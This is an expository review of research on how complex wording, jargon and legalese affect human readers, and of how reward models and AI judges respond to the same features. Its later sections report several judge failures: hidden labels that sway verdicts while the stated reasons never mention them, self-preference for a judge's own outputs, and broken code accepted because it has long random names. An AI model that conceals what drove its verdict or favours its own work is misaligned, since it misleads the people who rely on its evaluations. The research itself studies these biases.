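### Legal language

Expert readers are not always indifferent to complex wording. In 2023, Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson tested whether lawyers, the readers most likely to be comfortable with legalese, actually are. In their earlier work, the clearest source of difficulty was long definitions inserted in the middle of a sentence, as in "The tenant, meaning any person who has signed this agreement or who lives with such a person, must give notice."

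MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that plain wording improved recall for both lawyers and nonlawyers. Nonlawyers recalled about 38 percent of what they read in legalese and between 45 and 50 percent of a plain version. Lawyers recalled about 45 percent of the legalese and more than 50 percent of the plain version. Nonlawyers reading the plain version therefore recalled at least as much as lawyers reading the legalese.

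The recall test involved 105 American lawyers, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. A separate group of more than 100 rated the plain versions of the contracts higher in overall quality and saw no difference in enforceability. They also thought clients would be more likely to sign the plain versions, and said they would be more willing to hire the person who wrote them.

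Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, thinks the comparison was too easy. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, Adams notes that one of the study's passages contains "scienter", "inter se" and "hereinbefore". Among contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, 13 contained "scienter" and 3,742 contained "negligence". The "simple" version still reads like ordinary legalese to Adams, so lawyers attached to the traditional style could reject the complex passage and accept the simple one. Adams also objects to the question about enforceability, arguing that contracts with the same meaning are equally enforceable, so the question tests lawyers' knowledge more than their taste.

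This criticism weakens the claim that lawyers want plain English in general, but not the narrower finding that they dislike extreme legalese, which is closer to needless complexity anyway. An average also doesn't show how many lawyers disagree, and Adams has met plenty who defend the old style.

People use such language even without legal training. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even laypeople use legalese*, found that people wrote more convoluted text when asked to draft an official law than an unofficial legal text of equal conceptual complexity. The researchers suggest that convoluted wording signals authority. Similarly, nearly two-thirds of Oppenheimer's students admitted to using a thesaurus to make the content of their essays seem more valid or intelligent. But writers' expectations are poor evidence of how readers will react, as the journalists' guesses about headlines illustrate.

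### When readers reward complex wording

Some evidence suggests that formal words can make a writer seem more competent. In *Expectation States*, Nath (2007) gave 139 American students a list of formal and informal synonyms. The students thought a stranger would seem more competent using the formal ones. But they judged single words, so their answers mostly reflect a belief about vocabulary, the kind that leads people to look for more formal synonyms when they write.

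Nath's other questionnaire tested whether the belief held for whole messages. In it, 247 students read short messages in which someone explained their choice in a visual puzzle. Each message had a formal and an informal version, and no student saw both. In one pair, "picked", "group", "bottom" and "spot" became "selected", "collection", "base" and "locale", and the average competence rating rose from 3.81 to 5.34. The formal version was also rated higher in three other pairs, and one pair showed no clear difference.

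The result reversed in the remaining pair, where the formal version scored 4.36 and the informal one 5.75. Nath suggests that the wording was too formal or too awkward. That doesn't explain why students also rated the informal version as much more formal (5.69 compared with 3.65), even though it used "plus" where the other used "moreover". If the two versions were swapped in the data, that would explain both results, and the formal version would have scored higher in five of the six pairs.

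Nath's results conflict with Oppenheimer's less than they seem to. A college student can read "selected" or "incorrect" without effort, so fluency theory gives no reason to expect a penalty, and the words can suggest education or care. Some of them also changed the meaning. In the pair that differed least, "a hint of" became "evidence of", which makes a stronger claim. These messages show that a slightly formal register can help a writer, but they provide little evidence about words that readers find hard.

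#### Jargon in explanations

Cruz and Lombrozo studied words that readers did find hard, and their experiments are the best evidence that people sometimes reward such words. About 730 people took part in each of three experiments, on circular explanations, minimal explanations and complete explanations that described each step between cause and effect. The researchers either added jargon to the plain text or replaced some of the plain words with it. The table shows the change in average ratings from the plain version, based on their reported figures. Changes of 0.10 or less were not statistically significant.

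| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Readers found circular explanations harder to understand but more satisfying when jargon replaced plainer wording, which fluency theory alone would not predict. Jargon raised the satisfaction score of circular explanations from 2.81 to about 3.5, still below the 4.40 that plain complete explanations scored in a separate experiment.

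Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, but made only the circular ones more satisfying. Perceived expertise alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. Jargon made explanations more satisfying when readers could sense a missing step for it to fill. The effect also appeared in a more realistic test, in which the explanations were written as social media posts and each reader saw them either with jargon or without it.

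The illusion weakened when people had to use the explanation. In one experiment, participants rated an explanation, answered a follow-up question about it and then rated it again. In another, they tried to explain the phenomenon themselves before the second rating. Trying to explain it lowered satisfaction with the jargon versions by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain versions rose by 0.13. Someone who reads two chatbot answers and clicks on the better one doesn't do either task first, and most of the readers in the studies above didn't either.

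Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* quotes the psychologist Lombrozo as saying, "In many cases, jargon can be a good cue to expertise". The mistake is to treat jargon as an explanation when none has been given.

*Idea Technology and Ideology* describes experiments by Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying, especially the bad ones. Experts thought the neuroscience made the good explanations worse, but any reference to the brain impressed non-experts, with or without jargon. Some of readers' apparent preference for technical wording may therefore be a preference for explanations that seem to mention a physical cause.

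#### Legal advice from a model

Lay readers have also preferred harder text when it offered them practical advice. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, collected answers from ChatGPT and three lawyers to 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. Readers living in Britain rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, on a scale of 1 to 9. Fifty readers who did not know the source gave the model's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' answers 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new readers, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. In another group that knew the source, the difference was not statistically significant.

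The model's advice scored 72 on the Lix readability formula and the lawyers' advice scored 57, where higher scores mean harder text, 50 is difficult and 60 is very difficult. Lix adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words longer than six letters. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality.

The study did not vary complexity, though, and the answers differed in other ways that could matter more. The model's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170. The lawyers also hedged. When a tenant asked about eviction over a dog that the landlord had allowed verbally, the model wrote that the earlier consent could count as a waiver of the "no pets" clause. The lawyer called a similar point "a hard argument to make" and then explained the law on changing a lease. A tenant who wanted to keep the dog would probably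 feel more confident acting on the model's answer, regardless of how long its words were.

Most readers also could not check the substance of the advice. Another question gave a garbled name for a traffic law. The lawyer worked out which act the person probably meant, while the model repeated the garbled name. The study shows that hard wording did not stop people from preferring an answer they found convincing. It does not show whether they would have liked the same advice even more in plain English. Testing that would require comparing plain and complex versions of the same advice.

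### Which readers, texts and questions

Reversals like these are probably common in fluency research. Kehl and Landwehr (2023), in *Robustness of Fluency Effects in Marketing Research*, pooled 159 comparisons from marketing experiments and found an average fluency effect of 0.61 standard deviations. The analysis is preliminary and covers marketing material in general, so it doesn't measure the penalty for long words. Real differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 84.3 percent of the variation in results. If the studies were about equally precise and the true effects followed a bell curve, roughly one in five of those effects would run in the opposite direction.

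Much of the difference in results among the wording studies varied with the question researchers asked. People, including lawyers, nearly always understand plain wording better. They also tend to prefer it when asked about overall quality, as the lawyers and Bharadwaj and colleagues' annotators did. Ratings of the author's intelligence or competence have favored plain wording in some studies and complex wording in others.

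How strongly the same readers prefer simpler versions of the same texts can depend on what they are asked. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, readers mostly found the simplified summaries easier to understand. But when they were asked which version sounded more natural, they chose the simplified one in only 36 of 92 judgments and the original in 14, and saw no difference in the other 42. One reader found the original closer to conventional scholarly style. People who are asked to pick the "better" text have to decide for themselves how much weight to give each of these qualities.

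The evidence that readers penalize complex wording is strongest for texts that are complete without the harder words, such as Oppenheimer's dissertation abstract, the contracts, and Cruz and Lombrozo's complete explanations. The penalty disappears or reverses when jargon hides a gap that readers would otherwise notice. There is also little reason to expect a penalty when the formal word is as easy to read as the informal one.

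The evidence that readers penalize complex wording is strongest for students and for adults reading outside their own field. Lawyers also penalize it, at least in extreme legalese, but the professional writers showed no sign of doing so with headlines, and reviewers of machine learning papers rewarded long general words as recently as 2018. Someone who asks a chatbot about exercise and can follow the answer will probably prefer the plain version. That is much less certain for a question about planning law or a medical diagnosis, where the reader may be unable to tell whether hard words hide a missing step.

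## Matched rewrites shown to people and to models

The experiments on dissertation abstracts, contracts and headlines tested only people, so they can't show whether a model judge would have chosen differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two directly by giving crowd workers and preference models the same pairs of answers, one plain and one full of jargon. The strength of their evidence depends on how they made the pairs.

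### Why one rewrite is not enough

Answers with jargon tend to differ from answers without it in other ways too, and may be longer or more often right. Comparing the average scores a reward model gives each group therefore doesn't show whether it rewards the jargon itself. A researcher can reduce this problem by having a language model add jargon to an existing answer and then comparing the scores of the two versions. But language models also tidy up the text they rewrite, so the versions can still differ in more than jargon.

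Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *RATE* with a property that should not affect a reward model's score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one to begin with a consonant. One review opened with "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model scored it at −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone comparing these two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points.

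The solution is to rewrite the rewritten text and compare the two versions. In the second rewrite, GPT-4o put "It was" back at the start and left the typos corrected, and the score stayed at −5.6. The two versions start with different letters but both have the typos corrected, and the difference between their scores is correctly zero. When the researchers added more typos, the error from the single rewrite grew, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

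A little algebra shows why this works. Suppose a reward is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the tested property and equals T₁ when the text has it and T₀ when it doesn't. The other part, e, depends on everything that a rewrite might disturb. For a text that starts out with the property,

original − first rewrite = (T₁ − T₀) + (e₀ − e₁)

second rewrite − first rewrite = (T₁ − T₀) + (e₂ − e₁).

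The original author's habits determine e₀, while the rewriting model's tendencies determine e₁ and e₂. If the model makes the same other changes to texts whether it adds or removes the property, e₁ and e₂ cancel out on average over many texts. The method also assumes that the two parts of the reward add up, so that a typo lowers the reward by the same amount with or without the property.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found much larger effects of complexity when they simply compared averages than when they used the double rewrite. Much of the apparent effect of complexity therefore came from other features that complex answers tend to have. One reward model, trained to be less sensitive to length and other surface features, may even have penalized complexity.

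For the jargon test, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer with jargon, and then rewrote the jargon version in plain language. People and preference models compared only the two rewrites.

Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, but they left that restriction out of the jargon instructions. For those rewrites, they asked for "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon" to suit a technical audience, and then for common language that non-experts could easily understand. The jargon versions may therefore contain slightly more information than the plain ones, as the exercise answer did with "lipolysis". If so, the readers who chose the plain versions preferred them despite getting slightly less information.

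Averaging the reward differences would cancel out stray differences within pairs, but the researchers counted how often the jargon version scored higher. In a count, stray differences don't cancel and tend to push the result towards 50 percent, so a reward model with a small but steady bias against jargon could look almost neutral.

### Skew and miscalibration on ten invented pairs

Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the tested feature. The same calculation on the majority votes of human readers gives the human skew. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human majority disagree. (In machine learning, "miscalibration" more often means that a model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy, which is a different matter.)

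In the invented results below, J means that the jargon version won and P that the plain version did.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | J | J | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P |
| Judge A | P | J | J | J | J | J | P | P | P | P |
| Judge B | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | J | J |

People chose the jargon version in two of the ten pairs, so the human skew is 20 percent. Judge A chose it in five, for a skew of 50 percent, and disagreed with people on pairs 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a miscalibration rate of 50 percent. Judge B has the same skew as people but disagreed with them on four pairs. A rule that always picks the plain version would have a skew of zero and would disagree with people on only two pairs. Judge B would look perfect if judged by skew alone, but the rule predicts readers' choices better.

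### What people and reward models chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, meaning here agreeing with the user too readily. The questions for the jargon test were single English sentences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each pair received three judgments, and each crowd worker could judge at most three pairs. The judgments therefore came from at least 100 people, so a few readers with odd tastes can't have produced the result.

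The four reward models had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and their developers trained them all on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 labeled pairs. Because the models share this training data, their results are closer to one test repeated than to four independent tests. The prompted judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

After removing ties and three-way splits, the researchers had 91 jargon pairs left. People preferred the jargon version in 19 of them, or 20.9 percent. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, but even allowing for that, people clearly preferred plain wording.

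The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. They picked the jargon version 47.5 percent of the time on average, and picking it at random at that rate would have led to disagreement on about 49 percent of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). Their choices therefore contained almost no information about which version readers preferred. Always choosing the plain version would have cut the disagreement to 20.9 percent.

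In most of the disagreements, the reward models chose jargon and people preferred plain wording. If they disagreed on exactly half the pairs, the two skews imply that this happened in about 38 percent of all pairs, and that the models chose plain wording when people preferred jargon in about 12 percent.

None of this amounts to inversion. However, with 91 pairs, the margin of error on the reward models' average is about ten points, and one of the four models could have preferred jargon even if the average doesn't show it.

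Using majority votes for the human figure makes the gap between people and reward models look somewhat larger than it is. The published agreement rate of 77.3 percent counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two-thirds, so all three readers must have agreed on only 29 of the 91 pairs. If the dissenters in the other 62 picked the opposite version rather than declaring a tie, at least 81 of the 273 individual votes, or about 30 percent, were for the jargon version. A reward model gives one verdict per pair, as a single reader does, so 30 percent is arguably the fairer comparison. But individual readers disagreed with the majority on their pair only 22.7 percent of the time, less than half as often as the reward models did.

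People and reward models came closer to having opposite preferences on length. People chose the longer version in 33.7 percent of pairs and the models chose it in 60.1 percent, although the margin of error on the models' share just reaches 50 percent. Length is relevant to complex wording because longer versions often have fancier words too. In the researchers' example, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training". But the longer answer also recommends at least 30 minutes of exercise a day and mentions the hormone cortisol, so some of its extra length adds information.

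The evidence on jargon is much weaker for chatbots prompted to act as judges. These judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues present the jargon results only in a chart, averaged over all three judges and without a stated figure, so the experiment doesn't prove that these judges prefer jargon.

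The paper's summary figures can lead readers to make that mistake. Its abstract reports that preference models favor the version with more of the tested feature in over 60 percent of cases. That average includes list formatting, which the reward models chose 89.5 percent of the time and people liked about as much. For length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models chose the version with more of the feature about 56 percent of the time on average.

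For each pair, the researchers measured how much more of each feature one answer had than the other, and correlated that difference with which answer won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Because these are averages, their opposite signs are little evidence that people and the model have opposite preferences on any particular feature. Length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with the reward models' choices and must account for a good part of the positive average.

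### Why the training labels favored jargon

Readers' dislike of jargon is harder to find in the labels used to train the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark which answers contained jargon in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4 percent of the time. This preference for jargon is small, and it would take about 500 such pairs to distinguish it from an even split. But it is the opposite of the preference in the matched pairs, where the figure was 20.9 percent.

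The most likely explanation is that jargon tended to come with more complete answers in the training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that the jargon answer is more complete in 62 percent of pairs, and that readers choose it in 75 percent of those pairs. In the remaining pairs, the two answers have equal content, and readers choose the jargon answer 21 percent of the time. Readers would then choose the jargon answer in about 54 percent of all pairs (0.62 × 75 + 0.38 × 21), even though they dislike jargon as much as the crowd workers did.

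The researchers also suggest that jargon is more noticeable when nothing else varies. A reader comparing two versions of one answer can hardly miss it, while a reader comparing two unrelated answers may be thinking about which one is right. The two explanations have different consequences. If jargon merely came along with better content, the labels were sound and the reward model learned the wrong pattern from them. If readers overlook jargon unless a plain version is beside it, the matched pairs exaggerate how much it bothers them in ordinary use, where they see only one answer.

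Differences in the questions could also contribute. Some training questions were technical, and people who ask technical questions may want technical terms. The 54.4 percent figure combines these questions with the rest.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify small quirks in their training data. That fits length well, since length had a correlation of only −0.09 with people's choices in the matched pairs, but it doesn't fit jargon. The reward models chose jargon 47.5 percent of the time, less often than it was chosen in their training labels. They seem to have learned roughly the preference in those labels, which was close to none. There is also no sign that the models can't detect jargon, since retraining on corrected pairs brought their jargon skew down to just over 23 percent, close to the human figure.

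The labels these reward models learned from did not separate jargon from substance, so the jargon result is still compatible with the explanation that a judge reproduces readers' labels.

### How far the jargon result reaches

All the questions were in English and each called for a single answer. In a longer conversation, a user can ask what "adipocyte" means or show by their wording that they already know, and a good judge would take that into account.

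The crowd workers had not asked the questions themselves, and the researchers did not select them for expertise. They are a reasonable stand-in for the general public, but a reward model for specialists shouldn't necessarily match their judgments. The questions used to test vagueness were about language technology, and the researchers did the human labeling for those themselves. Their labels are more expert, but they knew the purpose of the study.

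GPT-4o wrote every version, so the pairs only show jargon as one model writes it. It was told to add jargon, and probably added more than a person would or than a chatbot does unprompted. A judge whose scores don't change with heavy jargon might respond differently to light jargon. People might too, since slightly formal words raised competence ratings in Nath's experiment.

The three prompted judges also date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger models. A stronger judge should be better at assessing the substance of an answer, and so rely less on wording. But it might also have learned the association between technical wording and quality more thoroughly. Finding out would require showing the same pairs to newer judges, which would take little work because the human judgments already exist.

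### Needless complexity in computer code

Code has an advantage over prose for these tests because a program either solves its task or doesn't. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 beginner-level programming problems in each of five languages, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution. They asked model judges whether each solution was correct, then changed the code in ways that didn't affect what it did and asked again.

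One of these changes, which the researchers call illusory complexity, added a function that the program never calls. It changed the judges' accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but in no consistent direction. For Python programs, GPT-4o became stricter and recognized 77.7 percent of the correct solutions, down from 84.7 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient and caught 56.8 percent of the incorrect ones, down from 63.5 percent.

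Moon and colleagues tried adding more of these functions only with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the direction of the effect became clearer. With eight of them, the judge accepted 89.3 percent of the correct Python programs, up from 79.7 percent, and 53.4 percent of the incorrect ones, up from 36.5 percent. They acknowledge that this may be length bias rather than a preference for complexity, because the programs had grown to more than five times their original length.

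Their test of variable names is closer to a test of needlessly complex wording. They replaced each name, such as "total_sum", with 24 random letters. This shifted verdicts towards "correct" in 80 percent of the combinations they tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 51.8 percent of the incorrect Python programs after the change, almost 12 percentage points fewer than before.

Random names of two or more letters made the judge more lenient, and the effect grew as the names got longer. One-letter random names made it stricter, though they mean just as little, so the leniency probably doesn't arise simply because meaningless names make errors harder to spot. The judge seems to reward the length or apparent sophistication of the names themselves. The result also counts against the idea that judges favor probable text, since a name made of 24 random letters is very improbable.

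Moon and colleagues then asked the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict. This should have helped a lot if judges rely on appearances mainly when they can't check the substance. It helped somewhat with the random names, which lowered accuracy on incorrect programs by 7.4 points instead of 11.7. It made little difference to the effect of the unused function, which lowered accuracy by 5.2 points instead of 6.7. However, writing test cases is a weak form of checking, and the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs fell.

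No human readers took part, so these results can't show that model judges prefer wording that people dislike. In one respect they are stronger evidence against the judges, because accepting a broken program for its long variable names is a mistake, while preferring jargon in an essay may only be unusual taste.

### Literary nonsense and hidden labels

Christoph Heilig, of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested a more literary kind of complexity on OpenAI's GPT models. He started with a plain text, which The News quotes as beginning "The man walked down the street. It was raining." The models rated increasingly far-fetched variations of it out of 10 for literary quality. They consistently gave "pseudo-literary" nonsense higher ratings, even with their reasoning features switched on, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026).

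As with the random variable names, the models rewarded wording that was both elaborate and improbable, which is consistent with their having learned to associate elaborate wording with good writing. Literary quality is a special case, though, because readers of fiction often want some strangeness, and the opening about the man in the rain is dull. Readers' ratings of the same sentences would be needed to show whether the models reversed human taste or exaggerated it.

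Asking a judge why it preferred one text would be an easier way to find out what influenced it, if the answer could be trusted. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether it could be by attaching false labels to pairs of answers and stories. A label might date a text to 1950 or 2025, or attribute it to an expert or to an uneducated author. Six model judges chose the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

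On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labeled 2025 than when the other one was, and it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Favoring recent information makes some sense for factual questions but much less for stories, where Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points, also without mentioning the dates. Two other judges cited the dates in about half of their reasons on factual questions, and the dates influenced them too.

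The judges also favored texts labeled as the work of experts or educated people. If they also treat technical wording as a sign of such an author, that could explain a preference for jargon, but labels are more explicit than wording, and the experiment did not vary the wording. A judge that prefers a jargon-heavy answer may well cite the answer's accuracy or depth rather than its wording, so reading the judge's explanations is a poor way to check for the preference.

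## Text probability and self-preference in model judges

A judge's explanations can leave out what influenced its verdict, but its probabilities are easier to inspect. Anyone who can run the model can measure the probability it assigns to each of two answers and check whether it tends to choose the more probable one. Such a tendency would be a model's closest equivalent to people's preference for text that is easy to read. But it wouldn't necessarily favor plain wording, because text that a model rates as probable can be quite different from text that people find easy.

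Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than its quality warrants. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to that model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) suggest in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that low perplexity is why judges favor their own answers, even when the answers aren't labeled by source.

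### Perplexity and judges' verdicts

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two models' answers to one query and a person's vote between them. For each pair, they calculated the difference between the two answers' perplexities under the judge, then sorted the pairs into bins by that difference. Within each bin, they compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer. If low perplexity mattered only because predictable answers tend to be better, the judge's choices should have followed people's choices from bin to bin.

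Wataoka and colleagues could test six judges this way, and four of them followed perplexity more closely than people did. These were small, early chatbots, but Llama models up to version 3.1 showed the same pattern. At the same difference in perplexity, the four judges favored the more expected answer about equally whether or not the pair included their own answer. The researchers conclude that self-preference is a preference for familiar text, whoever wrote it.

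One of those four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, doesn't fit this conclusion well. It favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, and its own answers had lower perplexity on average, yet it slightly underrated its own answers compared with people. Something other than perplexity must have lowered its ratings of them. The test also left out GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models in the study, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexity values.

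GPT-4's verdicts may have had a different cause. When one user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The voter and GPT-3.5 both chose the list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suspect that in close cases GPT-4 favored answers that followed its own policies, such as stating its limits first. It would then be favoring a way of answering, whether or not the words were probable.

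### Separating self-preference from quality

Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing how often GPT-4 agreed with voters who chose its answer and with voters who chose another model's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5 percent of the time when voters chose its answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they chose the other one. Their bias score is the difference, 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1.

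A fair judge could get a score like this. Voters chose GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of these pairs, since GPT-4 was much stronger than most of its rivals. Suppose its answer was better in 95 percent of them, and voters picked the worse answer 8 percent of the time. Votes against GPT-4 would then make up 12.2 percent of the total (0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 92), and well over half of them would be mistakes. A judge that always chose the better answer would agree with nearly all the votes for GPT-4 but only 38 percent of the votes against it, which would give the judge a bias score of about 0.62.

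In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to take quality out of the measurement by comparing the judge with three other models, which they call gold judges:

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold judges' win rate for the same answers.

Comparing a judge's scores with those of gold judges can change which judge appears biased. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 percent against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50 percent. The gold judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5 percent, so Qwen had underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama had overrated itself by 4.5. Without the gold judges' score, Qwen would have seemed to be the biased one.

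Small models had by far the largest DBG scores. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 overrated its own answers by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. This is a reason for caution about Wataoka and colleagues' perplexity results, which come mostly from small models.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether style contributes to self-preference. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. After the "attractive" rewrite, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Larger models' scores fell by only a point or two, which could be chance with 500 questions. Wording therefore seems to account for a good part of a small model's self-preference, though a rewrite can also remove real differences in quality. The researchers didn't compare plain with complex wording.

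The DBG score can miss a preference for complex wording because the gold judges are language models too. On 100 answer pairs, their verdicts matched human ones 74 percent of the time, so the models could share preferences that people don't have. If the judge and the gold judges all favored technical terms equally, subtracting one win rate from the other would cancel out that preference. A DBG score of zero therefore doesn't show that a judge's preferences in wording match those of human readers.

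Model judges seem to share some preferences. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had nine models compare human-written summaries with model-written ones, all about 100 words long. The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but one chose the model's summary more often when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one, even if the model that wrote it had only a billion parameters. No people rated the summaries, so the human ones may have been worse. But if models assign high probability to one another's phrasing, a preference for probable text would also produce this result, and it would favor other models' answers as well as the judge's own.

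### Judges that recognize their own text

Another explanation is that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this on news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They showed a model two summaries, one its own, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

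They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models were more than 90 percent accurate. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize them. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or readability. These copies followed the same linear relationship, so the researchers found no sign that fine-tuning itself had produced it.

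They also labeled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labeled with their own name. The swap had no clear effect on the other collection or on Llama 2. A label can evidently influence a judge, but judges are normally given only the text, without source labels.

Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate as explanations for self-preference, since a model might recognize its own text because it finds the wording probable. If familiarity explains the preference, a judge should rate another author's text as highly as its own when it finds both equally probable, whereas if recognition explains it, the judge should still favor its own text.

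Self-preference also doesn't seem to require the ability to spot machine-written text. *The Unreliable Judges* (2026) compares how six language models and 71 human experts grade free-text responses. The models strongly preferred their own responses, but neither they nor the experts could reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written a response. This is only indirect evidence against the recognition account, because telling one's own text from other models' text is a different task.

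### Comparing texts with similar perplexity

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested both explanations in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In rubric-based evaluation, a judge decides whether an output meets each of several criteria. For two of their three benchmarks, a computer program could check the answers. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed criteria that its own output had failed, and divided this rate by the rate for unrelated models' output. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5, for example, wrongly passed 38 percent of the tests that its own programs had failed and 1.9 percent of those that other models' programs had failed, a ratio of about 20. GPT-5's rare mistakes are probably harder to spot, but that explains only part of the gap. When programs were grouped by how hard they were to judge, the ratio stayed above 7 in three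 of the four groups.

For each of nine judges with publicly available weights, the researchers sorted all outputs into four equal groups by perplexity under that judge. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output. The table gives the resulting ratios.

| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own output, recognized | Own output, not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tests | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
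| Medical conversations | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Checkable instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On the programming tests, the judges still favored their own output over other output in the lowest-perplexity quarter. Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence that perplexity doesn't explain self-preference. But the comparison is coarse. A judge's own outputs rarely fell in the other three quarters, so even within the lowest quarter they may well have had lower perplexity than the rest. The ratio of 1.03 for medical conversations is even weaker evidence, because these nine judges had almost no self-preference on that benchmark to begin with (their ordinary ratios average 0.99).

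The difference is much clearer when the results are split by recognition, at least for programs. When judges didn't recognize their own programs, they graded them more strictly than other models' programs. But a judge may also be more likely to label a program as its own if it assesses the program as correct. In that case, the favorable assessment would lead to the recognition.

None of this tests wording very directly, because whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on its prose. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used ordinary language in *Fairness or Fluency?*, where judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question, sometimes in two different languages. For one multilingual judge, they report a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between its preference for an answer and that answer's relative perplexity, so differences in perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to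 16 percent of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

The link to wording may be stronger or weaker than this correlation suggests, because Zhou and colleagues removed differences in style. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in the judge's own style before measuring perplexity, and they counted only the words that carried the answer. The correlation therefore mostly reflects content. A judge with accurate knowledge of the subject should assign the correct answer a higher probability, and choosing it on that basis is reasonable.

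*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. A judge from each of four model families compared answers from all four families. No judge evaluated its own answers, but answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from other judges. The answers were also more predictable to judges in the same family. The published log-probabilities give an average perplexity of about 2 for those judges and about 4 for the others.

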